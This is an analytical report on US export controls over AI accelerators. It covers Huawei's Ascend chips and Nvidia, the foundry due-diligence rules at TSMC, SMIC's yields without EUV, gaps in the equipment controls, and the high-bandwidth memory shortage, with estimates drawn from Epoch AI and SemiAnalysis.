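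The announcement at first stated that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls, but BIS soon softened this to a warning about the risk. China's commerce ministry nevertheless protested and threatened legal action against anyone who helped to enforce the guidance. A data-centre operator in Kuala Lumpur that also buys from American companies has good reason to take the warning seriously, but a Chinese company that cannot get enough Nvidia chips has much less to lose. Huawei's sales within China have grown since the announcement.

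The guidance complicates the claim that a refused customer will go to Huawei, because Washington can make buying Huawei chips risky too. It also creates a problem for proponents of chip exports, who want foreign buyers to choose American technology because it is better and more dependable. Legal threats against a competitor's customers may persuade other governments that relying on American suppliers is politically risky.

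The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies will test how those data centres respond. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion of data-centre revenue in 2027, far more than Nvidia earned from the H200 in China. Technopolis News reports that Nvidia could lose business in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and cites Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer, who says data centres there might turn to its rivals. Operators who want to keep their Chinese customers would need a large supply of chips from outside American control. To supply them, Huawei would have to divert chips that companies in China are already waiting for.

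### How portability affects the argument

The case for exports depends on how hard it is to move software, and it runs into trouble whichever way that turns out.

If porting is easy, selling chips to Chinese developers does little to keep them on CUDA in the long run, because they can leave as soon as a good alternative appears. A ban also does Nvidia little lasting harm, since customers who switched to Huawei could return just as easily once sales resumed. Exports would then mainly give China more compute, which is what critics object to.

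If porting is hard, CUDA keeps developers on Nvidia chips, and a ban hurts them more at first because their code will not run well on the chips they can still get. But the ban also gives them and their government a strong reason to pay for an alternative. They would pay much of that cost only once, because later ports can reuse the software, so a second ban would hurt less. Developers who have invested heavily in CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA, might then be as reluctant to leave Huawei as they once were to leave Nvidia.

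The ports described in the previous two sections fall between these cases. Inference now moves to Ascend within days when the model's developer cooperates, but no one has shown a frontier pretraining run there. Developers therefore depend on CUDA most for pretraining, and the chips that would best keep them on it are those that would help China train stronger models. Selling chips for inference might carry less risk for the United States, but developers already depend less on CUDA for that work.

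AI agents that write kernels are likely to weaken the argument further. They make it easier to leave CUDA whether or not Nvidia sells to China, so a sale today may not keep developers on CUDA for as long as proponents expect. They would also reduce the value of export controls, because they would help a developer barred from buying Nvidia chips recover sooner.

The remaining disagreement is largely about timing. A ban helps the United States early, while China is short of compute and its software is unfinished, but the harm comes later if Huawei becomes a strong competitor worldwide. Someone who expects the next two or three years of AI development to be decisive will therefore prefer to withhold the chips. There is more reason to worry about what developers learn to use if the contest lasts decades, but anyone making that argument would still need to explain how Nvidia could keep customers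 whose government is determined to move them to other chips.

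## Foundries and lithography as chokepoints shared by rival chip designers

Even if Nvidia never recovers its Chinese customers, the United States still has a hold on AI chips through TSMC, which manufactures and usually packages chips for Nvidia's American rivals as well. It makes Nvidia's Rubin and Amazon's Trainium3 on its 3-nanometre lines, and AMD's MI455X from a mixture of 2- and 3-nanometre dies. (A die is a single piece of silicon cut from a wafer.)

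Samsung agreed in July 2025 to make AI chips for Tesla in a deal worth $16.5 billion, so some designers have an alternative to TSMC. If more of them used it, US officials would need to deal with two or three foundries, all American or from allied countries, and each would still need ASML's EUV machines.

Having more chip designers makes it harder for a foundry to know who each customer is and what its chips are for. TSMC has already made one very large mistake in checking this.

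### How American law reaches a foundry in Taiwan

BIS can claim authority over a chip that TSMC ships from Taiwan to Malaysia, even though the chip never enters the United States, because of how TSMC made it. Under the foreign direct product rule, as set out by BIS, the chip must be of a controlled type, such as one that exceeds the TPP limits. It must also be the direct product of listed American technology or software, or come from a plant in which a major component is itself such a product. The plant condition gives the rule most of its reach, because every advanced foundry uses American machines. One American-designed etching machine on the production line can be enough, even if the designer, the foundry and the buyer are all foreign.

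BIS originally applied the rule to chips bound for certain countries, or for companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it to every destination in January 2025, according to the law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Establishes Export Control Framework* (2025). BIS kept this worldwide scope when it withdrew most of that rule, according to Morrison Foerster. An accelerator going from TSMC to a German company therefore falls under American law, but BIS requires licences only for particular destinations, customers and uses.

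The rule probably covers Huawei's chips too, as BIS argued in its guidance on Ascend, but BIS can enforce it far more easily at TSMC than at SMIC. TSMC has strong reasons to comply because it earns most of its revenue from American customers and needs a steady supply of American parts. SMIC has less reason to comply because the US has already cut off much of what it could withhold.

### The Ascend dies that TSMC made

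The United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. In October 2024 the analysis firm TechInsights took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B and found a die made by TSMC. The order for the die had come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which denied doing business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and BIS put Sophgo on its trade blacklist in January 2025.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) estimates that Huawei got more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC. The 910C, Huawei's best chip at the time, uses two dies, so this was enough for about 1.4 million of them. It also estimates that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, and that both numbers would have been much lower without the TSMC dies.

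The case shows that a chokepoint gives a government control only if the company that holds it can tell its customers apart. TSMC's dominance made the failure worse, because a single deceived supplier could provide more good dies than SMIC could make in months. It also made the supply easier to cut off. Once TSMC discovered the deception, it could stop production, and Huawei could not take the design to another foundry outside China that was as capable and still unaware.

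An order for millions of large dies from an unfamiliar company should stand out when only Nvidia and AMD place such orders, but less so when dozens of start-ups, cloud companies and carmakers all want their own accelerators.

Patel and colleagues believed in September 2025 that Huawei was still using shell companies to get network switches and server processors from TSMC, even after the Sophgo case. They believed TSMC was making the processors on its more advanced 5-nanometre process. Neither TSMC nor the US government has confirmed either claim. These parts do not perform the AI calculations, but Huawei needs them to connect Ascend chips into large machines, and each one that TSMC makes leaves SMIC more capacity to make Ascend chips.

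### What a foundry must now check

BIS had tried a lighter approach in 2023, telling foundries to look more closely at any order for a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM. BIS (2025) explained in its January 2025 foundry due-diligence rule why this had not worked. A chip with fewer transistors could still exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a die just under the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts sometimes stopped the foundry from opening the customer's design file, and performance is hard to judge even with the file.

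The 2025 rule therefore requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that any logic chip made at the 16/14-nanometre node or finer, or with non-planar transistors, is a restricted data-centre accelerator. They must get a licence wherever accelerators need one, unless a trusted party vouches for the chip. The table shows who can vouch for a chip, and what the November 2026 rule changed for designers that are based in certain countries or have a parent company there.

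| Who vouches for the chip | What they must state | Still available to designers from the listed countries? |
|---|---|---|
| An approved or authorised designer | TPP and performance density are below the limits | Yes, if the designer qualifies |
| The foundry, if it packages the chip itself outside China and other embargoed countries | The finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors | No |
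| An approved packaging company | The same | No |

BIS vets approved designers in advance. Its original list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Broadcom, OpenAI's partner in designing Jalapeño. OpenAI itself was not on the list. Authorised designers are companies with headquarters in Taiwan or certain allied countries that have not yet been vetted. They give the foundry information about themselves, and the foundry reports it to BIS every quarter along with what they bought. Since April 2026, a designer can keep this status for only 180 days after applying for full approval.

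A foundry can approximate the transistor count without seeing the design by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the process can fit into a square millimetre. TSMC's 7-nanometre process fits roughly 90 million, so a die reaches the limit of 30 billion at about 333 square millimetres. Two dies of 200 square millimetres would each pass, but together in one package they have 36 billion transistors and fail. For chips without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029.

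BIS put the reporting duty on foundries because few of them can make such chips, while they work with a much larger number of designers and packaging companies. This is the clearest official use of the foundry as a shared chokepoint. BIS does not have to find every new designer, because they all have to use one of these few foundries.

The industry objected mostly that the rule covers too many harmless chips. The American trade association SIA (2025) asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, and the small shared wafers on which several customers test prototypes. It pointed out that a packaging company may have to vouch for a finished product before it has received the silicon. It also asked whether to count "dummy" transistors, which do no computing and only keep the surface of the die even during manufacture. None of these complaints undermines the basic design, but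 they suggest that the burden falls unevenly. Nvidia is already on the list and needs only to supply its figures, while a start-up has to apply for approval or find someone else to vouch for it, so a rule meant to handle many designers could make it slightly harder for new ones to enter the market.

For more than a year it was unclear how far the rule applied. In August 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, complained of "ambiguity" over whether TSMC could send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without the checks, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*. The doubt probably arose because BIS had built the foundry rule on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which it stopped enforcing in May 2025. Without that requirement, a foundry could presume that a die was an accelerator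 and still conclude that it needed no licence to send it to Singapore, for example.

### What the November 2026 rule narrowed

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts data centres that serve Chinese companies and also deals with part of this. It requires licences for accelerators going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. For designers from these five countries, and from those that already faced licence requirements, it also removes the two routes that rely on a transistor count.

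The US has closed routes for AI chips through South-East Asia, targeting Chinese-funded companies there that keep each design under 30 billion transistors and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make it, according to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*. Smaller designers without approved status had been the main users of these routes. Six of the 24 approved packaging companies are Korean, including Samsung, so the Korean industry expects to lose some business.

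A designer in Singapore can still apply for approval, but BIS refuses to consider companies headquartered in embargoed countries, including China, reasoning that they might be pressured to give foundries false information. Chinese designers therefore cannot rebut the presumption, and a foundry needs a licence to make even a modest phone or television chip for them if it uses a process from the past decade or so. Within days, TSMC had reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers, with smartphone, television and car chips among those at risk (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*).

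That is a large sacrifice to catch a few disguised accelerators, though it might also leave SMIC with less capacity for AI chips, which Washington would welcome. Patel and colleagues had noted that SMIC was freer to make AI chips because Chinese phone companies such as Xiaomi and Oppo could have their processors made at TSMC. If those companies now turn to SMIC, they will compete with Huawei for the same scarce wafers, but they will also bring SMIC money and experience.

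The remaining weakness is that a shell company in an unlisted country would face fewer obstacles than one in Malaysia. BIS can add countries to the list, but it will normally do so only after noticing a problem there.

### Making 7-nanometre chips without EUV

SMIC makes its most advanced chips with DUV alone. ASML's best DUV machines use 193-nanometre light, and the finest parallel lines they can print in one exposure repeat about every 76 nanometres. The tightest wiring on a 7-nanometre chip repeats about every 40 nanometres. (The "7" is a trade name, and nothing on the chip is that size.) EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and can print such lines in one exposure.

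With DUV, the manufacturer has to split the pattern. It prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. Alternatively, it coats the sides of each printed line and then removes the line itself, leaving two thin lines in its place. Repeating this gives four. The manufacturer can get below 40 nanometres this way, but each repetition adds several coating, etching, cleaning and measuring steps.

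The extra steps take up machine time, so a factory with a fixed number of machines finishes fewer wafers. They also create more chances for error. The two sets of lines must line up almost perfectly. If the wires and the gaps between them are each 20 nanometres wide, a shift of 5 nanometres narrows one gap by a quarter, and a slightly larger error can ruin the die.

TSMC made its own first 7-nanometre chips with DUV in 2018, so the technique can work. Patel and colleagues attribute SMIC's poor yields to an immature process, export controls and the size of the Ascend die. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC still gets substantially fewer good dies from each wafer than TSMC does at a similar node. It also cites a JP Morgan estimate that turning a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend takes about eight months, compared with about three at TSMC. At that pace, a factory that starts 20,000 wafers a month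 has 160,000 in progress, and engineers wait much longer to learn whether a change has worked.

### From wafers to working dies

A standard wafer is 300 millimetres across and holds about 90 whole dies of 600 square millimetres, a typical size for a large accelerator. In the simplest model, defects land at random and any defect kills the die:

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit area)

The table applies this to a factory that processes 20,000 wafers a month. The two yields are illustrative because SMIC does not publish its yields.

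| | Lower yield | Higher yield |
|---|---|---|
| Defects per square centimetre | 0.20 | 0.085 |
| Yield | 30% | 60% |
| Good dies per wafer | 27 | 54 |
| Good dies per month | 540,000 | 1,080,000 |
| Chips per month, at two dies each | 270,000 | 540,000 |

Doubling the yield adds as many working dies as a second factory would, and export controls can't easily prevent it. At the lower yield, SMIC would have needed more than five months at this output to match the 2.9 million dies that Huawei got from TSMC.

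Yield falls sharply as dies get larger. At 0.20 defects per square centimetre, a 100-square-millimetre phone processor has a yield of 82%, compared with 30% for the accelerator. SMIC has therefore had good commercial reasons to give most of its advanced capacity to phones. The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because a designer can switch off a faulty core and sell the rest of the die, as Huawei does with many of its Ascend 950s.

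Patel and colleagues write that at most 20,000 wafers a month would produce millions of Ascend dies a month. At 90 dies per wafer, that would be only 1.8 million a month even if every die worked, so Patel and colleagues presumably meant millions a year.

### How much can SMIC and Huawei make?

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that SMIC would be able to process 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of that year, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware reported more recently that SMIC aims to increase its capacity at 7 and 5 nanometres five-fold over two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and to reach 500,000 by 2030. The five-fold increase implies a starting point of about 20,000, less than half the earlier estimate of 45,000. The same article gives total capacity for 22 nanometres and below as 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025, and 50,000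 to 60,000 or more in 2026. If that is right, 45,000 was probably too high for the most advanced chips alone.

The targets also warrant caution. Going from 20,000 wafers to 100,000 takes many machines, and SMIC would need another fivefold increase to reach half a million by 2030. Announced targets also give little information about yield, and the difference between a 30% and a 60% yield matters as much as the disputed number of wafers.

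Huawei planned to make about 750,000 Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, using SMIC's latest process. If each needs two dies of the size assumed above, fewer than 5,000 wafers a month would be enough, even at the lower yield. Either SMIC gives Ascend a small share of its lines, or its real yield is well below 30%, or something else is limiting Huawei's production. Patel and colleagues argued that the limit was memory, and expected SMIC to stop being the bottleneck for Ascend by the end of 2025.

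Huawei is also building its own factories. Patel and colleagues cited reports that plants they believe Huawei owns and runs could together out-produce SMIC by 2026. In 2026, Tom's Hardware still described two dedicated plants, whose ownership was unclear, as future additions that could exceed the current output of SMIC's comparable lines once fully operational. Huawei's plants have therefore probably progressed more slowly than the forecast suggested, but they would give China a second advanced manufacturer and BIS more sites to identify and restrict.

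### Gaps in the equipment controls

SMIC's expansion depends on foreign machines, and the controls on those machines are much looser than the ban on EUV. Patel and colleagues reported in 2025 that ASML could still sell its NXT:1980 DUV machines to China, including to some SMIC sites, although these can make 7-nanometre chips and probably finer ones if a government is willing to pay for low output. The rules cover sales to factories that make advanced chips, but the same machine can also make older ones, so their effect depends heavily on what the buyer says a factory is for.

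Export controls also leave a gap when allied governments adopt them at different times. The United States usually exempts Dutch and Japanese companies from its equipment rules because their governments have controls of their own. But when Washington adds a restriction, those governments often adopt it six months later or not at all. American companies have to stop selling at once, while Chinese factories place rush orders with suppliers elsewhere. Many of the main Japanese suppliers earned well over 40% of their revenue from China. Neither Japan nor the Netherlands had matching controls on re-exports, so a restricted machine could reach China through another country.

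Parts and servicing matter because these machines need constant maintenance. Since October 2022, American companies and citizens have needed a licence to support advanced Chinese factories, but foreign engineers work under their own countries' rules. Patel and colleagues also point to subsystem makers such as the Swiss company VAT Group, which can supply Chinese toolmakers with essential components because Switzerland has no equivalent controls. In January 2025 BIS restricted products and software that improve the resolution of existing DUV machines or how accurately they align successive exposures. This was a sensible target because alignment limits repeated exposure, but the restriction does not cover improvements that Chinese engineers develop themselves.

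Huawei has exploited these gaps. According to Patel and colleagues, it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, and became the world's fourth-largest buyer. Some purchases go through companies with no obvious link to Huawei. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule that automatically extended its trade blacklist to companies owned by listed firms, but it suspended the rule in November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps the rule suspended until 10 January 2027, so a listed company's new subsidiaries are not automatically covered before then.

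The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2026, would give the Netherlands and Japan a limited time to bring their controls on equipment and servicing into line with American ones. If they did not, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies' machines through the foreign direct product rule. The American industry has an interest in equal treatment, and SIA has repeatedly asked the US government to coordinate with other supplier countries. ASML's machines contain American parts, which gives the United States legal leverage, but the threat would be awkward to carry out because TSMC, Intel and Samsung cannot make leading chips without ASML. A serious dispute with the Dutch government would also endanger the cooperation that has kept EUV out of China.

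### Do the controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

China is trying to build its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had finished a prototype early that year. It filled almost an entire factory floor and produced EUV light, but it had not made a working chip. The government aimed to make chips with it by 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The Dutch government has kept EUV machines out of China since 2019, so even the official target implies a delay of nine years. A machine that could make a few working chips would also need much more development before it could run day and night in a factory.

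China is closer to making its own DUV machines than its own EUV machines. The Financial Times reported in September 2025 that SMIC was testing a DUV machine from Yuliangsheng, a Shanghai company connected to the toolmaker SiCarrier. Huawei set up SiCarrier to copy foreign firms' equipment, according to Patel and colleagues, and SiCarrier has raised $2.8 billion.

Critics of the controls say the controls caused all this. Chinese foundries used to prefer foreign machines, because a factory that saves money on an unproven tool can lose far more in ruined wafers. Local toolmakers therefore had few demanding customers and little chance to find the faults in their tools. The controls gave SMIC a reason to tolerate those faults and gave Beijing a reason to insist on domestic tools. At the end of 2025, Reuters reported that China was requiring chipmakers to buy at least half the equipment for new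 capacity from domestic suppliers. SIA similarly complains that foreign customers have responded to American rules by designing their products to avoid American chips.

The argument is convincing for etching, cleaning and coating machines, where Chinese companies already had working products and mainly lacked buyers. It is less convincing for lithography, because China wanted its own EUV machines before the ban, and the prototype shows how long they take to develop even with former ASML staff and almost unlimited funds. Unrestricted sales would not necessarily have slowed Chinese toolmakers, since Chinese engineers can also learn from imported machines. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei bought more than $9 billion of foreign equipment, partly to use and partly to take apart and copy.

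Controls that only the United States enforces are the hardest to defend on either view. They give Chinese factories a reason to replace American machines, and while the replacements are unfinished, Dutch and Japanese suppliers provide much of what SMIC needs to expand.

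## High-bandwidth memory as a limit on every chip designer

Huawei could make more Ascend chips if it had more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to produce enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of the older 910Bs, but forecast that Huawei would ship only 805,000 chips because it lacked enough HBM for the rest. The Chinese government seems to see the same bottleneck. In trade talks that year, it asked Washington to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

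American designers compete for the same high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia will take 52% of the world's supply in 2026, leaving the rest to Google, AMD, Amazon and others. Even Nvidia is cutting the memory specification of its 2027 flagship chip because HBM is scarce and expensive.

### How manufacturers build HBM

HBM is a stack of thin dies of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers. The manufacturer etches holes in the silicon and fills them with copper to make vertical wires, known as through-silicon vias. It grinds the wafer down to a few tens of micrometres, cuts it into dies, and joins 8 or 12 of them with tiny solder bumps. The stack sits with the processor on the layer of silicon wiring described earlier, which has room for thousands of connections that would not fit on a circuit board.

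Accelerators need these connections because memory speed often limits inference, as the comparison of the H20 and the H100 showed. Stacking also fits more memory into the limited space beside the processor.

Stacking memory is difficult because one bad layer can ruin the whole stack. If 98% of layers are sound and properly joined, about 85% of eight-layer stacks will work (0.98⁸) and 78% of twelve-layer ones. At 90% per layer, those figures drop to 43% and 28%. Testing dies before stacking them helps, but manufacturers can't test the joints until they have made them.

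SK Hynix earned 50% of the world's HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research figures in Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026). All three had long experience of making DRAM and do the stacking themselves. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, already has 10% of global DRAM revenue and is only a couple of years behind them in ordinary memory. But it started late on stacking, and it has to catch up with rivals that release a faster generation every few years (HBM2E, HBM3, HBM3E and now HBM4). Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM is about two generations behind the best.

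### The December 2024 controls

BIS restricted HBM on 2 December 2024 and gave companies until 31 December to comply. The control is based on memory bandwidth density, a stack's bandwidth divided by its area. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) gives the threshold as 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which covers HBM2 and all later generations. Each stack in Huawei's newest chip delivers about 1,000 gigabytes per second, so to fall outside the control it would need an area of about 500 square millimetres, larger than one of the chip's processor dies.

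The foreign direct product rule extends the control to HBM made in South Korea. Exporters need a licence to send it to China or another D:5 country, or to supply Chinese companies elsewhere. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), officials review applications with a presumption of denial unless the recipient is a foreign company without a parent company in an embargoed country.

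An exception covers slower HBM, below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, because American and allied companies have some harmless chips packaged in China. If a Chinese company does the packaging, it must return the chips to the memory supplier, which counts the stacks inside. A discrepancy of more than 1% stops further shipments until the supplier can explain it.

The month's delay before the compliance date weakened the controls. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung, which had struggled to sell its HBM to Western chip designers, exported seven million stacks to China in that month. They put China's total purchases from all suppliers at 13 million.

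BIS also restricted machines for etching through-silicon vias, including those that can make holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide. The American company Lam Research needs a licence to sell such machines to China, but Tokyo Electron of Japan does not, according to Epoch AI. Most dicing and bonding machines are unrestricted. CXMT bought years' worth of equipment in 2024 because it expected to be put on the US trade blacklist, but in September 2025 it was still not listed. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET are also developing the stacking process, so a control aimed only at CXMT would miss part of the effort.

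### From stacks to accelerators

The number of accelerators that a supply of HBM allows is:

accelerators = stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per accelerator

A 910C has 128 gigabytes of memory, and most of the stockpiled stacks held 16 gigabytes, so each chip needs eight stacks. Thirteen million stacks would therefore supply about 1.6 million 910Cs, which matches the figure Patel and colleagues give. This is an upper limit because it assumes that Huawei got every stack and ruined none in packaging.

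Epoch AI is more cautious and assumes that Huawei got 80% of the stockpile, or 10.4 million stacks. By the end of 2025, Huawei had built about 300,000 910Bs with four stacks each and 610,000 910Cs with eight each, for a total of 6.1 million stacks. If 20% of packages failed, Huawei used 7.6 million stacks to make these chips. The remaining 2.8 million would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate. Huawei may also have used smuggled memory in place of some of the stockpile, leaving enough for another 150,000 910Cs, but the amount smuggled is very hard to estimate.

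Either way, Huawei can spend the stockpile only once, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

### Epoch AI's estimate for 2026

Epoch AI estimates how much memory Huawei can get from each source, assigns that memory to the chips it would fit, and converts the result into H100-equivalents. Its central estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, up from 800,000 in 2025. The last column of the table is calculated from the chips' speeds, and its total is slightly below Epoch AI's figure of 880,000.

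| Memory | Chip | Number made in 2026 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Foreign HBM obtained by the end of 2025 | Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 330,000 |
| Chinese HBM | Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | 40,000 |

Nvidia will make an estimated 5.9 million chips in the same year, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4% of Nvidia's, and at most 6% within Epoch AI's uncertainty range. By the same estimate, Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI compute, so all Chinese designers together would produce the equivalent of roughly 1.1 million H100s, just under 5% of Nvidia's total.

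These figures use peak speeds. Epoch AI thinks the real gap is wider, because Huawei's software gets less out of its chips.

### The forecast to 2028 and beyond

For later years, Epoch AI estimates what Huawei could make using only Chinese HBM. It uses SemiAnalysis's estimates that CXMT will devote 30,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, and allows five months to turn a wafer into a finished accelerator. It assumes Huawei gets 75% of CXMT's HBM in 2026, falling to 65% in 2028 as Cambricon, Alibaba and others take more, plus all the HBM from XMC, a smaller maker that produces a tenth as much as CXMT. The estimate for Nvidia is based on its share of global HBM, which falls to 44%.

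On these assumptions, Huawei would make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 and Nvidia nearly 100 million. Even at the edges of the uncertainty range, Nvidia would make more than twenty times as many as Huawei. Other Chinese designers, using their share of the memory, would bring China's total to around 1.5 million.

The gap comes mostly from memory in 2026, but about equally from memory and processors by 2028. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM as Chinese makers supply to Huawei, and its chips have 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which together make a gap of nearly 200 times. By 2028 Nvidia has only 11 times as much HBM but 9 times the computing power per gigabyte, for a gap of about 100 times. China's memory supply improves greatly, but weaker processors cancel out much of the gain.

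Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth, where its output is forecast to reach 3.2% of Nvidia's in 2028. The forecast also depends on how much memory Nvidia's Rubin Ultra has, which could be from 192 gigabytes to a terabyte per chip.

Smuggling would not close the gap. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei spent over $40 billion to obtain ten times as much foreign HBM in 2028 as Chinese makers supplied, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

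Epoch AI offers only a rough calculation for 2030. It assumes that Chinese companies will process two million DRAM wafers a month, well above the 1.4 million that some analysts expect, and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei could then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, at most 18% of what Nvidia is expected to make in 2028.

### Why Huawei's processors stay behind

Huawei's Ascend 950 delivers 2,000 teraflops at 4-bit precision, and Nvidia's B300 delivers 13,500. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead to grow to 17.5 times in 2027, but that figure compares Nvidia's Rubin with the same Ascend 950. Huawei plans to double performance with the Ascend 960 in 2027, which would reduce the ratio to about nine, and to double it again with the 970 in late 2028. The 970 would then roughly match the B200, which Nvidia introduced in late 2024. The estimate that Huawei will stay three to four years behind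 through 2030 is based on this comparison.

Even that requires Huawei to carry out a difficult plan. SMIC's next process fits only about 20% more transistors in the same area, so most of the fourfold improvement must come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Huawei also links more chips together to make up for each chip's lower performance, with up to 8,192 in a system due at the end of 2026, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack. But data in Huawei's system may have to cross several congested links to reach a distant chip, and Huawei has not published measurements of how much this slows the system.

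Huawei's longer-term plan is LogicFolding, which stacks one layer of processor circuits on another. Huawei is trying this on phone chips in 2026, intends to use it in an Ascend in 2030, and aims to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031. It reports that the first phone chip has 54% more transistors per square millimetre. Stacking will be harder for accelerators because their dies are larger and so more likely to contain a defect. At a defect rate that leaves 70% of 137-square-millimetre phone dies working, only 12% of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone stacks would work but fewer than 2% of the large ones. Huawei could improve these yields by testing dies before joining them. Nvidia is expected to stack its own processors in 2028, using a much finer process.

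### Chinese HBM at the end of 2026

CXMT's reported progress has been fast. Mujtaba reported in *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* that the company had delayed HBM3 to the second half of 2026. But by the end of August it was making small quantities of the next generation, HBM3E, and Alibaba and Cambricon were testing it for products in 2027, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT makes breakthrough in advanced memory chips, the Information reports*.

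The quality of CXMT's HBM3E is still poor. In October two people told Reuters that 20–30% of it was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. One of them said it performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3, as Popa reports. CXMT nevertheless expected to begin limited production before the end of the year. Its customers have few alternatives. In September, Huawei, Cambricon and two other Chinese designers raised their chip prices by 20–50% as memory costs rose.

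According to Downing's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026), Huawei already ships what it calls its own HBM but has not named the manufacturer. Downing also found in late November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026, so either the estimate is too high or some of the production is unreported. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust?* (2026) reports claims that Huawei secretly runs memory plants with the state-controlled company SwaySure. Huawei denies the claims.

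Huawei does not seem to expect Chinese suppliers to meet its needs soon. According to *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), it has told some customers that its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK Hynix memory, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. Both Korean companies say they comply with the export rules. A broker in Shenzhen said the price of one HBM3E unit had risen within a year from several hundred dollars to about $4,000. At that price, the four stacks in Huawei's 950DT would cost about $16,000, while Epoch AI assumes that Huawei sells the whole chip for about $20,000.

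At a conference in February 2027, Huawei will present an HBM design with twice the data-connection density of Samsung's and SK Hynix's current products, according to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026). Nobody has established how close the design is to production.

### Designing around the shortage

Half of the Ascend chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026 are 950PRs, which appear to need no HBM. The 950PR has the same processor dies as the 950DT but reads its memory at 1.6 terabytes per second instead of 4. Epoch AI infers from this speed, and from a purported photograph, that the memory resembles LPDDR, the kind used in phones. The HBM controls don't cover LPDDR, and CXMT makes plenty of it. CXMT's latest LPDDR matches its foreign rivals on published specifications, according to a phone industry source quoted in Yicai's *CXMT's USD4.3 Billion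 IPO Could Be Star Market's Second-Largest* (2026).

Patel and colleagues dismissed this option in 2025, arguing that slower memory was unsuitable for leading models and large-scale inference. The 950PR's specifications suggest they were too pessimistic. At 8 bits, it can do about 625 operations for every byte it reads, compared with about 590 for an H100. Huawei's processor is slow enough that cheap memory can keep it roughly as busy as HBM keeps an H100.

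The drawback is that each user gets slower output. The 50-gigabyte model from the earlier example can produce at most 32 tokens a second for a single user on a 950PR, compared with 80 on a 950DT. Huawei therefore sells the 950PR mainly for processing prompts and saves its HBM for chips that generate answers.

Epoch AI forecasts that Huawei could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's output through 2028, but the forecast leaves out chips with slower memory. In 2026, those chips provide three times as much compute as the ones with Chinese HBM. Huawei's published plans show no more chips with slower memory through 2029, but Huawei could change its plans if HBM stays scarce.

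### If yield or capacity doubled

CXMT and XMC would produce twice as many good stacks if they doubled either their yield or the number of wafers they use for HBM. The table applies this to Epoch AI's estimates, keeping Huawei's other sources of memory the same in 2026 and counting only Chinese HBM in 2028.

| | Chips with Chinese HBM, 2026 | All Ascends, 2026 | Share of Nvidia's compute, 2026 | Share of Nvidia's compute, 2028 |
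|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's estimate | 240,000 | 1.5 million | 3.8% | 1% |
| Yield or capacity doubled | 480,000 | 1.7 million | 4.4% | 2% |
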